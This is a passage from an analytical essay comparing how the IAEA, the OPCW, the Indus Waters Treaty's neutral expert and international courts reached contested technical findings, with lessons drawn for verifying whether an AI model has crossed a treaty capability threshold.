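The Board put off reporting Iran for more than a year. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) recounts that the Board demanded full cooperation in November 2025, and Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Iran had already called that agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out, so the resolution may have done little harm to inspections. In June 2026 the Board repeated both findings in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026.

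| Date | What the Board decided about Iran | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Non-compliance, and "not able to verify" | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demand for full cooperation | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Both findings repeated | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

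In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), the four governments behind the September resolution called reporting a "mandatory obligation" and then listed the meetings at which the Board had deferred it. They had wanted to give Iran time to change course, which was sensible diplomacy, but the Statute does not clearly permit the delay.

Russia, China and Niger voted against the report, and one state could not vote because it was behind on its payments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that continuing attacks made safe access "materially impossible". Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, complained that the attackers had disrupted the inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext. A foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran had never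 been in non-compliance and that about a third of the Board had withheld support, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Russia and China said in a joint statement with Iran that the report had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

The June 2025 finding came before the attacks and concerned older questions, so the attacks can't excuse it. They are a much better defense against the later complaint about access, at least for the bombed sites. But the Board had also asked for written information about Iran's stocks and facilities, which Iran could have sent without letting anyone into a war zone. Iran also gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the three months before the September vote.

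A "not able to verify" clause for AI would need an exception for evidence that the accusing state destroyed. If hackers working for that state wiped the servers that held the sealed copy of the model, the accused state should not lose the dispute because the copy is gone, but it should still have to hand over any surviving logs.

The report to the Security Council imposed no new sanctions by itself. The Arms Control Association judged in October that the council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure. In a dispute over a leading AI model, the accused state would quite possibly be the United States or China, either of which could veto measures against itself. Reporting to the council, the final step of the IAEA's procedure, would then be useless, and an AI treaty would have to attach consequences directly to the finding.

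The IAEA's pace would also be a problem for judging AI models. The agency questioned Iran for six years before the Board made a finding, and the report took another 15 months. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 between July and November 2026.

### South Korea and Syria

By 2022 there had been six cases of non-compliance, involving Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022). None concerned a great power, because agreements on the INFCIRC/153 model bind states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, while the United States, Russia and China chose which of their own facilities to open to inspection. We therefore can't tell from the Board's record how an AI council would treat the states most likely to build a dangerous model.

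The Board made no finding of non-compliance against South Korea, although the country admitted to nuclear experiments that it had not declared at the time. In 2004 it disclosed that its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%. Other scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s. The Director General called the failures to report a matter of serious concern. In November 2004 the Board agreed, but it noted that the quantities were small and that South Korea was cooperating, and it adopted no resolution.

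In Syria the inspectors had far less to examine. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, and by the time inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and built over the site. The inspectors found particles of man-made uranium, which Syria said came from the Israeli bombs. Syria refused further visits, and in May 2011 the Director General concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared.

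On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance for building an undeclared reactor and reported it to the Security Council. The vote was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 35 members supported the finding. The inspectors had reported that Syria "very likely" built a reactor, but the Board treated its construction as a fact. The Board never stated how likely a claim must be before it can be treated as fact.

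The Security Council took no action. In June 2025 Grossi reported that Syria's new government had agreed to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to the relevant sites. If he can establish what stood at Dair Alzour, the Board will learn whether its finding was right, at least 14 years after the vote.

### Inconsistency or judgment

A critic can make a strong case that the Board was inconsistent. It made no finding against South Korea, which had confessed to a better-proven breach and whose uranium came close to weapons grade. Yet it made a finding against Syria based on a probability, although Syria denied everything and no inspector ever saw its reactor. The Romanian case strengthens the criticism, because in 1992 the Board reported Romania to the Security Council over about 100 milligrams of plutonium that the Ceaușescu dictatorship had separated, roughly a seventh of South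 Korea's amount.

Unlike Syria, South Korea was an American ally. It had also not been fully open with inspectors, having kept them out of its laser laboratory before it disclosed the experiments. If a breach counts only when the offender has the wrong allies, other states learn to seek better allies. Iran has complained of similar bias for two decades, and the two-year gap between the 2003 report and the 2005 finding gives its complaint some support.

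The Board's defenders can reply that quantities and conduct matter. The agency assumes that a bomb needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium, and South Korea had separated less than a ten-thousandth of that. South Korea also opened its laboratories, and the experiments had stopped. Syria, by contrast, had apparently built a whole reactor, and it removed the evidence and kept inspectors away for three years. Sending every breach to the Security Council would treat a researcher's unreported experiment like a hidden weapons plant and give governments good reason to keep quiet about old violations they uncovered. Laboratory analysis can't determine how much weight quantities and conduct should carry, which is why the agency has a council of states.

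This is a good defence of discretion over the response but a weaker one of discretion over the finding, because the Board can find a breach and still be lenient, as it could have been with South Korea. In March 2004, eight months before it dealt with South Korea, the Board found that Libya had been in non-compliance. Libya had just volunteered to give up a secret weapons programme, so the Board praised its cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only".

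A finding can do harm even when it carries no penalty, as the bombing of Iran in June 2025 showed. A diplomat who expects a rival government to use a finding as an excuse for war has a legitimate reason to vote against it, even if it is true. But if a council often rejects true findings, people will eventually stop treating the absence of a finding as evidence that nothing is wrong.

In the invented case, suppose that both laboratories record 350 successes out of 620 (56%), enough for a crossing. A council with the IAEA Board's powers could still decline to find one because the accused state has apologised, or because it supplies the software in half the members' hospitals. If the treaty instead made the crossing official as soon as both laboratories' results passed the agreed mark, the council could still be lenient, for example by giving the developer three months to install safeguards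 instead of ordering a recall. But it would have to defend that choice with the 56% score on the record.

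## How the OPCW ruled on chemical weapons in Syria

A recorded score of 56% would not identify who released the model without safeguards. The accused state might blame a private company, or hackers who stole the weights and put them online. The OPCW had the same problem in Syria, where for years its inspectors could report that someone had used poison gas but had no authority to say who. In 2018 member states gave the organisation that authority by a majority vote, and Russia has disputed it ever since.

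### Two bodies and two ways of counting votes

All 193 member states belong to the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year. The Conference elects the Executive Council's 41 members for two-year terms, with a set number of seats for each region.

If the Council doubts that a state is complying, it can ask the state to fix the problem by a deadline. If the state does not, the Council can take the case to the Conference and recommend measures, and the Conference can suspend some of the state's rights. In especially grave and urgent cases, the Council must take the case directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

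The OPCW's Conference and Council both prefer consensus, and both need a two-thirds majority on matters of substance when consensus fails. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* explains that the Conference counts only votes for and against. But the Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against.

The Council's rule is much stricter than the simple majority at the IAEA. Under it, the IAEA Board would need 24 votes from its 35 members. The Board's finding against Syria over the suspected reactor, which got 17 votes, would have failed. Of the six votes on Iran listed earlier, only the one in February 2006 would have passed, and the report to the Security Council in September 2026 would have fallen one vote short. Some states might have voted differently if abstaining had counted against the decision. Even so, a country that the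 IAEA found in breach could well have avoided a finding at the OPCW on the same evidence.

### From what happened to who did it

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than a thousand people. It declared a stockpile and gave it up, but the gas attacks continued. In 2014 the OPCW's Director-General set up one team to look for gaps in Syria's declaration and another, the Fact-Finding Mission, to examine reports of attacks. The mission's mandate was to determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who.

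The inspectors were not allowed to assign blame, which probably helped them get into the country, since a government is more likely to admit people who can't accuse it. As a result, some reports named no culprit but left little doubt about who was responsible. One found that a chlorine cylinder had fallen through a hospital roof in an area where only the government and its allies flew aircraft.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Russia voted for it. According to Jakob's *Allegations of chemical weapons use in Syria*, the mechanism blamed Syria for four attacks and the Islamic State for two. It also reviewed the Fact-Finding Mission's work and corrected some of it.

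Russia agreed to extend the joint body's mandate in 2016, after three of its findings against Syria. The fourth, in October 2017, concerned Khan Shaykhun, where a sarin attack that April reportedly killed around 100 people. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused* quotes the joint body as "confident" that Syria was responsible. Russia vetoed another extension in November 2017.

Britain took the matter to the OPCW because no state has a veto there. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted by 82 to 24, with 27 abstentions, to create the Investigation and Identification Team inside the OPCW's secretariat. The team would name the perpetrators in cases the joint body had not settled. al-bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* welcomed the result because the Security Council could no longer block such findings.

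Russia objected that the new team went beyond what the convention allows. A document that the United Nations (2020) circulated to its members sets out the objection that the team contravenes both the convention's fundamental provisions and "the consensus principle enshrined in it". China also considers attribution an overstep.

The team set out the OPCW's legal basis in its first report, published in April 2020 (OPCW, 2020). The convention lets the Conference decide on "any questions, matters or issues" related to the convention, and requires the secretariat to carry out the tasks the Conference delegates. An annex also requires inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons.

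The argument from consensus is weak because the convention provides for a vote if 24 hours of further talks fail. The other argument is stronger, because if "any matter" is read literally, two-thirds of the states voting can give the secretariat almost any new power, whereas a single vote against a formal amendment defeats it. But inspectors already had to report where a weapon came from, and naming the air force that dropped it is a fairly small extension of that duty. The OPCW has the better case. The convention allows recourse to a court, but no court has ruled on the question.

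States drafting an AI treaty should include this power from the start. If a majority adds it after the first accusation, the accused state can say that the majority already had a culprit in mind.

### The evidence from Ltamenah

When the attribution team started work in June 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use of chemical weapons in 39 incidents, and the joint body had reached conclusions on six of them. The team chose to focus on nine of the other 33, beginning with three attacks on Ltamenah, a town in the Hama region, in late March 2017. Syria refused to deal with the team, so the team had to work from outside the country. It interviewed 20 people and received information from 16 member states.

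The case over the sarin attack of 30 March rested on several independent pieces of evidence. Flight data showed an Su-22 jet leaving Shayrat airbase at 5:36 a.m., and witnesses put the attack at about 6:00. Only the Syrian air force flew Su-22s in the area. Munitions experts matched metal fragments from the site to the M4000, a bomb only Syria had built.

Syria made its sarin by mixing two components, and the OPCW still had samples of one of them, DF, from the stockpile Syria gave up. Three designated laboratories analysed the samples, and one then made sarin from them. The by-products strongly matched the chemicals found at Ltamenah. The team knew of no other state or group that made sarin in this way.

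Syria and Russia had long alleged that armed groups staged such attacks, so the team considered whether one could have collected old bomb fragments from a Syrian test range and planted them. But two filling plugs from the bomb were still intact and very hard to open, and they contained traces of sarin production. Another part held the kind of grease that would lubricate the bomb's mixing paddle. The team also learned that Syria had tested the M4000 at that range with mustard agent, not sarin.

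The team also made a weaker argument, that people capable of such an elaborate hoax would have publicised it better. Hoaxers could stage an attack carefully and still publicise it poorly. The team acknowledged that the crater, considered alone, could also fit an explosion staged on the ground. It shared the full chemical analysis only with member states, so independent chemists can't check the strongest part of its case.

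Chemical analysis could not identify the source of the chlorine used in the 25 March attack, because chlorine is a common industrial chemical. The OPCW's finding on the attack therefore depends on witnesses, video, flight data and the damage to the hospital.

The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", meaning enough reliable information for an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that someone was involved. The team compared this with the standard for an arrest warrant at the International Criminal Court, which is well below the standard for a conviction. The team's evidence on the sarin attacks seems much stronger than "reasonable grounds" requires, and it called its conclusions the only ones that could reasonably be reached. It did not find enough evidence to say who in the chain of command had given the orders.

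The team also drew no inference from Syria's refusal to cooperate, whereas the IAEA Board can act on the grounds that the agency is "not able to verify" something. The team didn't need the inference because it had other evidence. In an AI dispute, if a state refuses to let anyone test an unreleased model, investigators may have no evidence except the refusal.

### From the report to a penalty

The attribution team had no power to find that Syria had broken the convention, so the report went to the Council. On 9 July 2020 the Council adopted a French proposal by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The proposal would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained.

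The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and all the chemical weapons it still had, and to resolve every open question about its 2013 declaration. It also ordered twice-yearly inspections of two airbases. Masterson (2020), in *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*, calls the decision the organisation's most formal finding of a violation since the convention took effect in 1997. Fu Cong, who headed arms control at China's foreign ministry, called it politically motivated.

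The team had reasonable grounds to believe that Syria used sarin in 2017. The Council went a little further and held, in HSToday's summary of the decision, that this use "by direct implication, establishes" that Syria had not declared and destroyed all its weapons. The inference is sound, since a state can't use weapons it no longer has, but the conclusion can't be more certain than the premise. The Council moved from "reasonable grounds to believe" to "establishes" without saying what standard it was applying. The IAEA Board had done much the same when it treated a "very likely" reactor in Syria as a fact.

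Syria did none of the three things, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended some of its rights.

| Date | Body | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Conference | Create the attribution team | 82 | 24 | 27 | 71 |
| July 2020 | Council | Set Syria a 90-day deadline | 29 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| April 2021 | Conference | Suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 68 |

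The Trench's count of the votes by region only partly supports Russia's description of the case as a Western campaign. In the Western group, 28 states voted for the suspension and none against. In Africa, 11 voted for it, 1 voted against, and 16 abstained. No region had more opponents than supporters, but the 87 supporters were fewer than half of all members. Eight states that had opposed the attribution team in 2018, including India and South Africa, abstained this time. Many governments apparently didn't want to defend Syria or to join its accusers.

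This was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights, according to Quinn and Masterson's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (2021). Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Council or hold office. It could still attend meetings, and it kept all its duties under the convention. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the penalty as largely symbolic. The suspension came four years after the attacks and did not persuade President Bashar al-Assad's government to declare its remaining weapons. A similar penalty would matter little to a state whose companies were earning billions from a forbidden AI model.

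### The dissenting inspectors and Douma

The most damaging dispute came from inside the OPCW and concerned an attack in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported that someone had used chlorine as a weapon there. The United States, Britain and France had bombed Syria a week after the attack, before the inspectors reached the site, so a finding that no chemical attack had happened would have embarrassed all three governments.

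Two months later, somebody leaked an engineering assessment by an OPCW inspector, Ian Henderson. He had studied two gas cylinders found in damaged buildings and thought it more likely that they had been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft. A second inspector, Brendan Whelan, complained that managers had rewritten an early draft to make the evidence look stronger than it was. He pointed out that the samples contained only traces of chlorinated chemicals, which might have come from other sources, and that toxicologists had doubted whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine.

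The Director-General, Fernando Arias, published the results of an inquiry in February 2020 and stood by the mission's report. He said that Henderson had not belonged to the mission or seen all its evidence, and that Whelan had left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. The mission had consulted outside engineers, who concluded that the cylinders had come from the air.

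Those are good reasons to give the final report more weight than an early draft. But the inquiry was about breaches of confidentiality, so it mostly explained why the two men were badly placed to judge and did not answer their technical points one by one. That would have looked like evasion to someone who already distrusted the OPCW.

The attribution team did address the technical points. In January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people it identified by name. It had reviewed 70 samples and 66 witness statements, modelled how the gas spread and simulated the cylinders' fall. It also examined the claim that the attack was staged and found nothing to support it. The team had considerably more evidence than either dissenter, but critics could still object that one part of the secretariat had cleared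 another.

Nobody can settle the matter by examining the cylinders again. The OPCW had told Syria not to open, move or alter them without permission. In July 2021 Syria reported that an attack in June had destroyed them at a different site from the one where inspectors had last seen them. In an AI case, the secretariat should therefore keep sealed copies of the disputed model in more than one country, if the developer can be persuaded.

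Henderson's objection was specific enough for other engineers to check. If the mission had printed it in the 2019 report with a detailed reply, readers could have compared the two. Instead, they learned of it from a leak, which made an ordinary technical disagreement look like a cover-up. Laboratories that retest an AI model should publish dissents in the same report as the count.

### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

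The Assad government collapsed in December 2024, and its successors opened sites and archives that inspectors had wanted to see for over a decade. Very few contested findings can be checked this way. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 suspected sites, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information on over 100 more.

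That month inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The United Nations (2026) says the weapons include the type of aerial bomb that the attackers used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets are of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026) says the inspectors also found hexamine, a stabiliser that links Syrian forces to the earlier attacks.

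These discoveries prove that the OPCW's inspectors were right to say for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete. In June 2026 the new government amended it to add facilities, materials and munitions.

They support the Ltamenah finding less directly. Assad's government had insisted that it had destroyed or converted all its M4000 bombs by November 2013, which would have made the government hard to blame for dropping one in 2017. A hidden stock of the same type of bomb badly undermines that defence, but it doesn't show who flew over Ltamenah on 30 March. Flight logs might show that. OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) reports that the organisation has asked the new authorities for logs and flight records that may bear on its open investigations. Investigators will have to authenticate whatever they receive, since Syria's new rulers fought Assad and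 have an interest in proving his guilt.

Evidence can still go missing. Another 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the change of government, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The discoveries have not persuaded Russia, whose delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

The OPCW's Council restored Syria's rights and privileges by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026). Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to regain them only after the Director-General reported that it had met all three of the Council's demands. In late May 2026 it had met none of them in full, and 19 of the 26 questions about its declaration were still open. But in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference had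 allowed the Council to restore the rights sooner if it saw progress, and added that this set no precedent.

This was reasonable, because continuing to punish a government that had opened the sites would have discouraged others from doing the same. The mistake was the original condition. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a completely accurate declaration is possible, partly because Israeli air strikes have made the remaining weapons harder to trace. An AI treaty would repeat this mistake if it suspended a state's rights until the state proved it had no other model above the threshold. A state can meet a requirement to hand over the disputed model and its training records.

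### Should the testers also say who is responsible?

The best reason to let one body handle both technical findings and attribution is that the evidence overlaps. At Ltamenah, the impurities that investigators used to identify the sarin were also evidence of who made it. If an AI model appears on the internet under a false name, the laboratory that tests its abilities is also well placed to compare its weights with those of known models and work out which company it came from. Keeping attribution out of the treaty body would leave it to the Security Council, where the United States, China or Russia can veto it.

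Naming a culprit may have hardened Syria's resistance, but it can't have caused it, because Syria was concealing weapons long before the attribution team existed. In OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council counts more than 11 years of obstruction by the former regime, and the attribution team had existed for only about half that time. The usual objection, that naming a culprit gives the culprit a reason to attack the measurement, still has some merit, since Iran, Russia and Syria rejected the Fact-Finding Mission's methods along with the attribution team's, although the mission named nobody.

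A better reason for separation is that a second team can catch the first team's mistakes. The joint UN-OPCW body could do this because it stood partly outside the OPCW. The attribution team is less independent because it investigates only attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission has already found to be real or likely. Since June 2025, a single office has coordinated both kinds of work in Syria. This saves money and spares witnesses repeated interviews, but it also makes an early error more likely to pass from one report to the next.

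An AI treaty should therefore give the two jobs to separate teams under the same secretariat. The laboratories would publish their count before anyone investigated responsibility, so that nobody could adjust it to suit a suspect. The second team would then trace the release, and could send the count back if it found a fault in it. "Reasonable grounds" would be enough to open a formal case against a state, but a penalty should require clear and convincing evidence.

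Most models would be easy to trace, because companies sell them under their own names. But suppose the accused state in the invented case says that thieves took the weights, removed the safeguards and released the model. The model's score of 56% would stand whether or not this was true. To test the claim, the second team would check the company's access logs and whether it reported a theft before or after the complaint. Even if there was a theft, the state might still be responsible. Under the chemical convention, a state can be responsible for failing to investigate or punish an attack by others on its territory. An AI treaty could similarly hold a state responsible for letting a company guard its weights carelessly.

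## Letting experts, judges or each state decide instead

In the invented case, the accused state may fear that governments on the council will vote with their allies regardless of the score, so it might prefer a treaty without a vote. States could give the ruling to a court or to a neutral expert, who is a specialist the treaty empowers to decide a technical question between them. They could also share the data and let each state draw its own conclusions, without appointing anyone to rule.

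### An engineer's ruling on a dam

In 1960 India and Pakistan signed a treaty on the rivers of the Indus basin. It gives Pakistan the use of three western rivers but lets India build hydroelectric plants on them within set design limits. Whether a plant complies may depend on the height of its gates or how much water it can hold back, so the treaty refers such disputes to a neutral expert, who is an engineer.

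The World Bank (2018), which helped negotiate *The Indus Waters Treaty* and appoints its neutral experts, describes three stages for handling disagreements. "Questions" go to a commission with one commissioner from each country, "differences" go to a neutral expert, and "disputes" go to a temporary court of arbitration. Under Article IX of the treaty, a question the commissioners can't resolve becomes a difference. Either commissioner can then send it to an expert if that commissioner considers it to be on the treaty's list of technical subjects. If it isn't on the list, or if the expert decides it is really a dispute, it can go to the court.

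This worked fairly well for Baglihar, an Indian plant on the Chenab river. Pakistan asked for an expert in January 2005, and the World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer. Water Power Magazine reports that he held five rounds of talks with the two sides and visited the site with them. One disagreement was over pondage, the water a plant stores so that it can vary its output. India had designed for 37.5 million cubic metres, while Pakistan argued for 6.22 million, according to *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert*, from the Indian Embassy in the US. In February 2007, 25 months after the request, Lafitte set it at 32.56 million. The midpoint was about 22 million, so he evidently did his own calculation instead of splitting the difference.

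Both countries claimed victory. Pakistan's water minister announced at a press conference that India's design violated the treaty and urged India to respect the binding verdict (Business Recorder's *Baglihar dam design violates treaty* (2007)). The Indian press celebrated too, according to an American diplomatic cable published by Dawn, because Lafitte had cleared the plant with minor changes. A decision on several design features gives each government something to announce at home, but a ruling that a model has crossed a threshold would leave the accused state with nothing to announce.

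Lafitte also had to interpret the treaty to apply it, and his interpretation did not last as well as the rest of his decision. In 2013, in a case about another Indian plant, a court of arbitration restricted India's freedom to empty reservoirs to flush out sediment. Pakistan treated the court's reading as conclusive for future plants and told India that it did not consider Lafitte's valid.

### Two tracks and a fight over which applies

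In the next case, India and Pakistan disagreed about who should decide before any engineer had looked at it. Pakistan objected to the designs of two more Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle, and in August 2016 it began proceedings to have a court of arbitration rule on them. In October India asked for a neutral expert to consider the same plants.

India could point to the clause that lets either commissioner send a technical difference to an expert, and to Article IX's bar on arbitration while an expert is dealing with a difference. A legal analysis in *The Indus waters treaty* (2026), from the Indian Embassy in Thimphu, adds that states can set up the court only by agreement or after negotiation or mediation has failed. Pakistan could reply that no expert was dealing with any difference when it asked for the court. The treaty supports both arguments. It has no rule for what happens when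 the two governments choose different tracks, and it gives the World Bank no power to choose for them.

The bank paused both requests in December 2016 and spent five years looking for a compromise. India opened the Kishenganga plant in 2018, during the pause. In October 2022 the bank gave up and appointed both an expert, the engineer Michel Lino, and a chairman for the court, Sean Murphy. India refused to take part in the court's proceedings. In July 2023 the court ruled unanimously that it had jurisdiction, and in January 2025 Lino ruled that he did too.

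The overlap became worse. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026), Lino intended to begin with pondage, because the other design questions depend on it. The court has since issued its own award on pondage, described in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026). In August 2025, it had also held that an expert's decision on a matter outside his competence "has no final or binding effect", according to a summary from the Permanent Court of Arbitration. If Lino's figure differs from the one the court's award implies, each government will have an official ruling to cite.

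India then left the expert's proceedings too, although it had started them. After a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025, it declared the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up what India calls its support for terrorism. Lino refused to suspend the case, because that would have let one party decide when the proceedings stop and resume. He held the next hearing without India, in Vienna that November, and he sends India the papers in case it wants to return.

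Lino had less power over the dam itself. Pakistan had asked him to seek India's promise not to pour concrete for the Ratle spillway, the channel that releases excess water, until after a site visit. He replied that the treaty didn't allow him to require such a promise, but he warned India that it might have to modify finished work, including concrete structures.

The court went further on 31 August 2026, ruling unanimously that neither country could suspend the treaty alone, according to The Wire's *India Rejects Hague Court of Arbitration's Indus Waters Treaty Award*. It also barred India from pouring concrete at Ratle above specified levels until 90 days after Lino's decision. That decision is due in July 2027, according to *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026). India replied that the court was illegally constituted and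 that its rulings would not affect India's projects. On 20 November India said its position on the treaty had not changed (Bishnu J, *India says no change in Indus Waters Treaty position*, 2026).

If Lino keeps to that date, his decision will come almost 11 years after India asked for it. More than half of that time passed before he was appointed, so the engineering wasn't the main cause of the delay. India left because of a terrorist attack unrelated to the spillways.

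An AI treaty with two tracks would invite the same dispute. Suppose the two laboratories in the invented case record 350 successes on 620 tasks, and in 30 of those successes the model found the file on a backup server rather than the main machine. The clause requires the model to retrieve the file "hidden in the target system". If the backup server is part of that system, the count is 350, which is above the 331 needed for a finding. If it isn't, the count is 320 and the case fails. The accusing state would call the backup server's status a technical question about how networks work, and the accused state would call it a legal question about what the treaty means.

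Mondaq's *Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration* recommends that future treaties set the order of the two procedures and specify which prevails. This is good advice, and following it can be simple. The laboratories could report both counts, 350 and 320, so that they would not have to interpret the treaty. A judge could then decide only which reading is right, with no power to reopen the count.

The treaty would also need to give someone the power to keep things as they are during the case. India may have to break up concrete if Lino rules against it, which is expensive but possible. But if a developer publishes a model's weights before the ruling, nobody can get them back.

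### Why states might reject an expert council

Governments may be reluctant to accept even a well-designed expert procedure. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts that would judge a different question, namely when AI has become safe enough for states to relax a limit on the computing power used in training. He expects states to disagree with such a council because they may weigh the risks differently, for example by caring more about mass unemployment and less about AI systems that escape control. They may also be more or less cautious than the council. A state that foresees such disagreements will see the council as a limit on its sovereignty and be less willing to sign.

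This is a good argument against asking experts whether a model is too dangerous, but a much weaker one against asking them how many tasks it completed, because the states themselves judged the danger when they set the limit at half of the pool. Finke similarly suggests giving the council narrower questions that the states have agreed are central to safety. But narrow questions don't remove the problem entirely. As software improves, somebody has to decide which new tools belong in the standard test setup, and a state that worries mostly about jobs may not want to pay for a stricter cyber test.

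### What judges do with scientific evidence

Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets two members that disagree about the convention's meaning or application refer the dispute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) "by mutual consent", so an accused state can refuse. The OPCW's Conference and its Executive Council can each ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question if the UN General Assembly authorises it. They could have asked for one on Russia's claim that the attribution team was unlawful, though the opinion would not have bound Russia.

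The Court's handling of science has improved since its 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*. Argentina had sued Uruguay in May 2006 over two pulp mills planned on their shared river. Both governments submitted a great deal of scientific material, and both put scientists on their legal teams, where the other side could not cross-examine them. The judges said these scientists would have been more useful as witnesses. The Court could have appointed its own experts but didn't.

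The Court found that Uruguay had failed to notify the two countries' river commission properly before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. Two judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, argued in a joint dissent that the Court could not weigh the scientific evidence properly without expert help. Their argument is persuasive, because the majority had to decide, among other things, whether phosphorus from a mill had caused an algal bloom, a question lawyers have no special skill in answering.

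Argentina also argued that a precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove the mill was safe. The Court held that such an approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. States that want an AI developer or its government to bear part of that burden should therefore write this into the treaty, since judges might not impose it otherwise.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, which Australia brought against Japan in May 2010, scientists appeared as witnesses and lawyers cross-examined them. The whaling convention lets a state license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan's programme aimed to kill about 850 minke whales a year. The judges asked whether the programme's design and methods were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and avoided ruling on what counts as good science.

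That question is much easier for a court to answer. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005 but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. It had not seriously studied whether it could make more use of non-lethal methods. Its own expert witness acknowledged that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose their sample sizes. In March 2014 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the programme did not qualify as research under the convention and ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

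Judges could examine the accused state's 46% in the same way. If its institute had allowed only one attempt at each task, they could ask why without understanding hacking. They could also check whether the institute had tried better software, and whether anyone had questioned the result before the government relied on it. The answers would help most with the question of breach, because they bear directly on whether the state acted reasonably in relying on its own test. But a careless test can still give the right result, so evidence of carelessness would not show that the model can complete more than half of the pool.

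Japan complied narrowly with the judgment by cancelling that programme. It then changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about research on living marine resources, and in late 2015 it started a smaller programme in the Antarctic. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission.

### The wrong experts

Judges who appoint their own experts can run into a different problem, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) found in a long dispute over beef. The European Union had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade cases, ruled that the ban was not based on a proper risk assessment, and the United States and Canada later imposed retaliatory duties. The EU commissioned new studies, rewrote the ban and in November 2004 challenged the duties, arguing that it now complied.

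The panel that heard the challenge consulted several scientists. Two of them had helped assess the same hormones for an international committee on food additives, run by two UN agencies. The EU's new studies criticised that committee's conclusions, so the panel was in effect asking the two scientists to judge criticism of their own work. The EU objected, but the panel kept them.

In October 2008 the Appellate Body held that the choice of these two scientists had denied the EU a fair hearing. It rejected the panel's scientific conclusions but couldn't reach any of its own, so nearly four years of litigation ended without resolving the scientific dispute. The ban and the duties remained in place. In 2009 the EU and the United States negotiated a settlement in which the EU agreed to import more hormone-free beef. Canada reached its own settlement with the EU in 2011.

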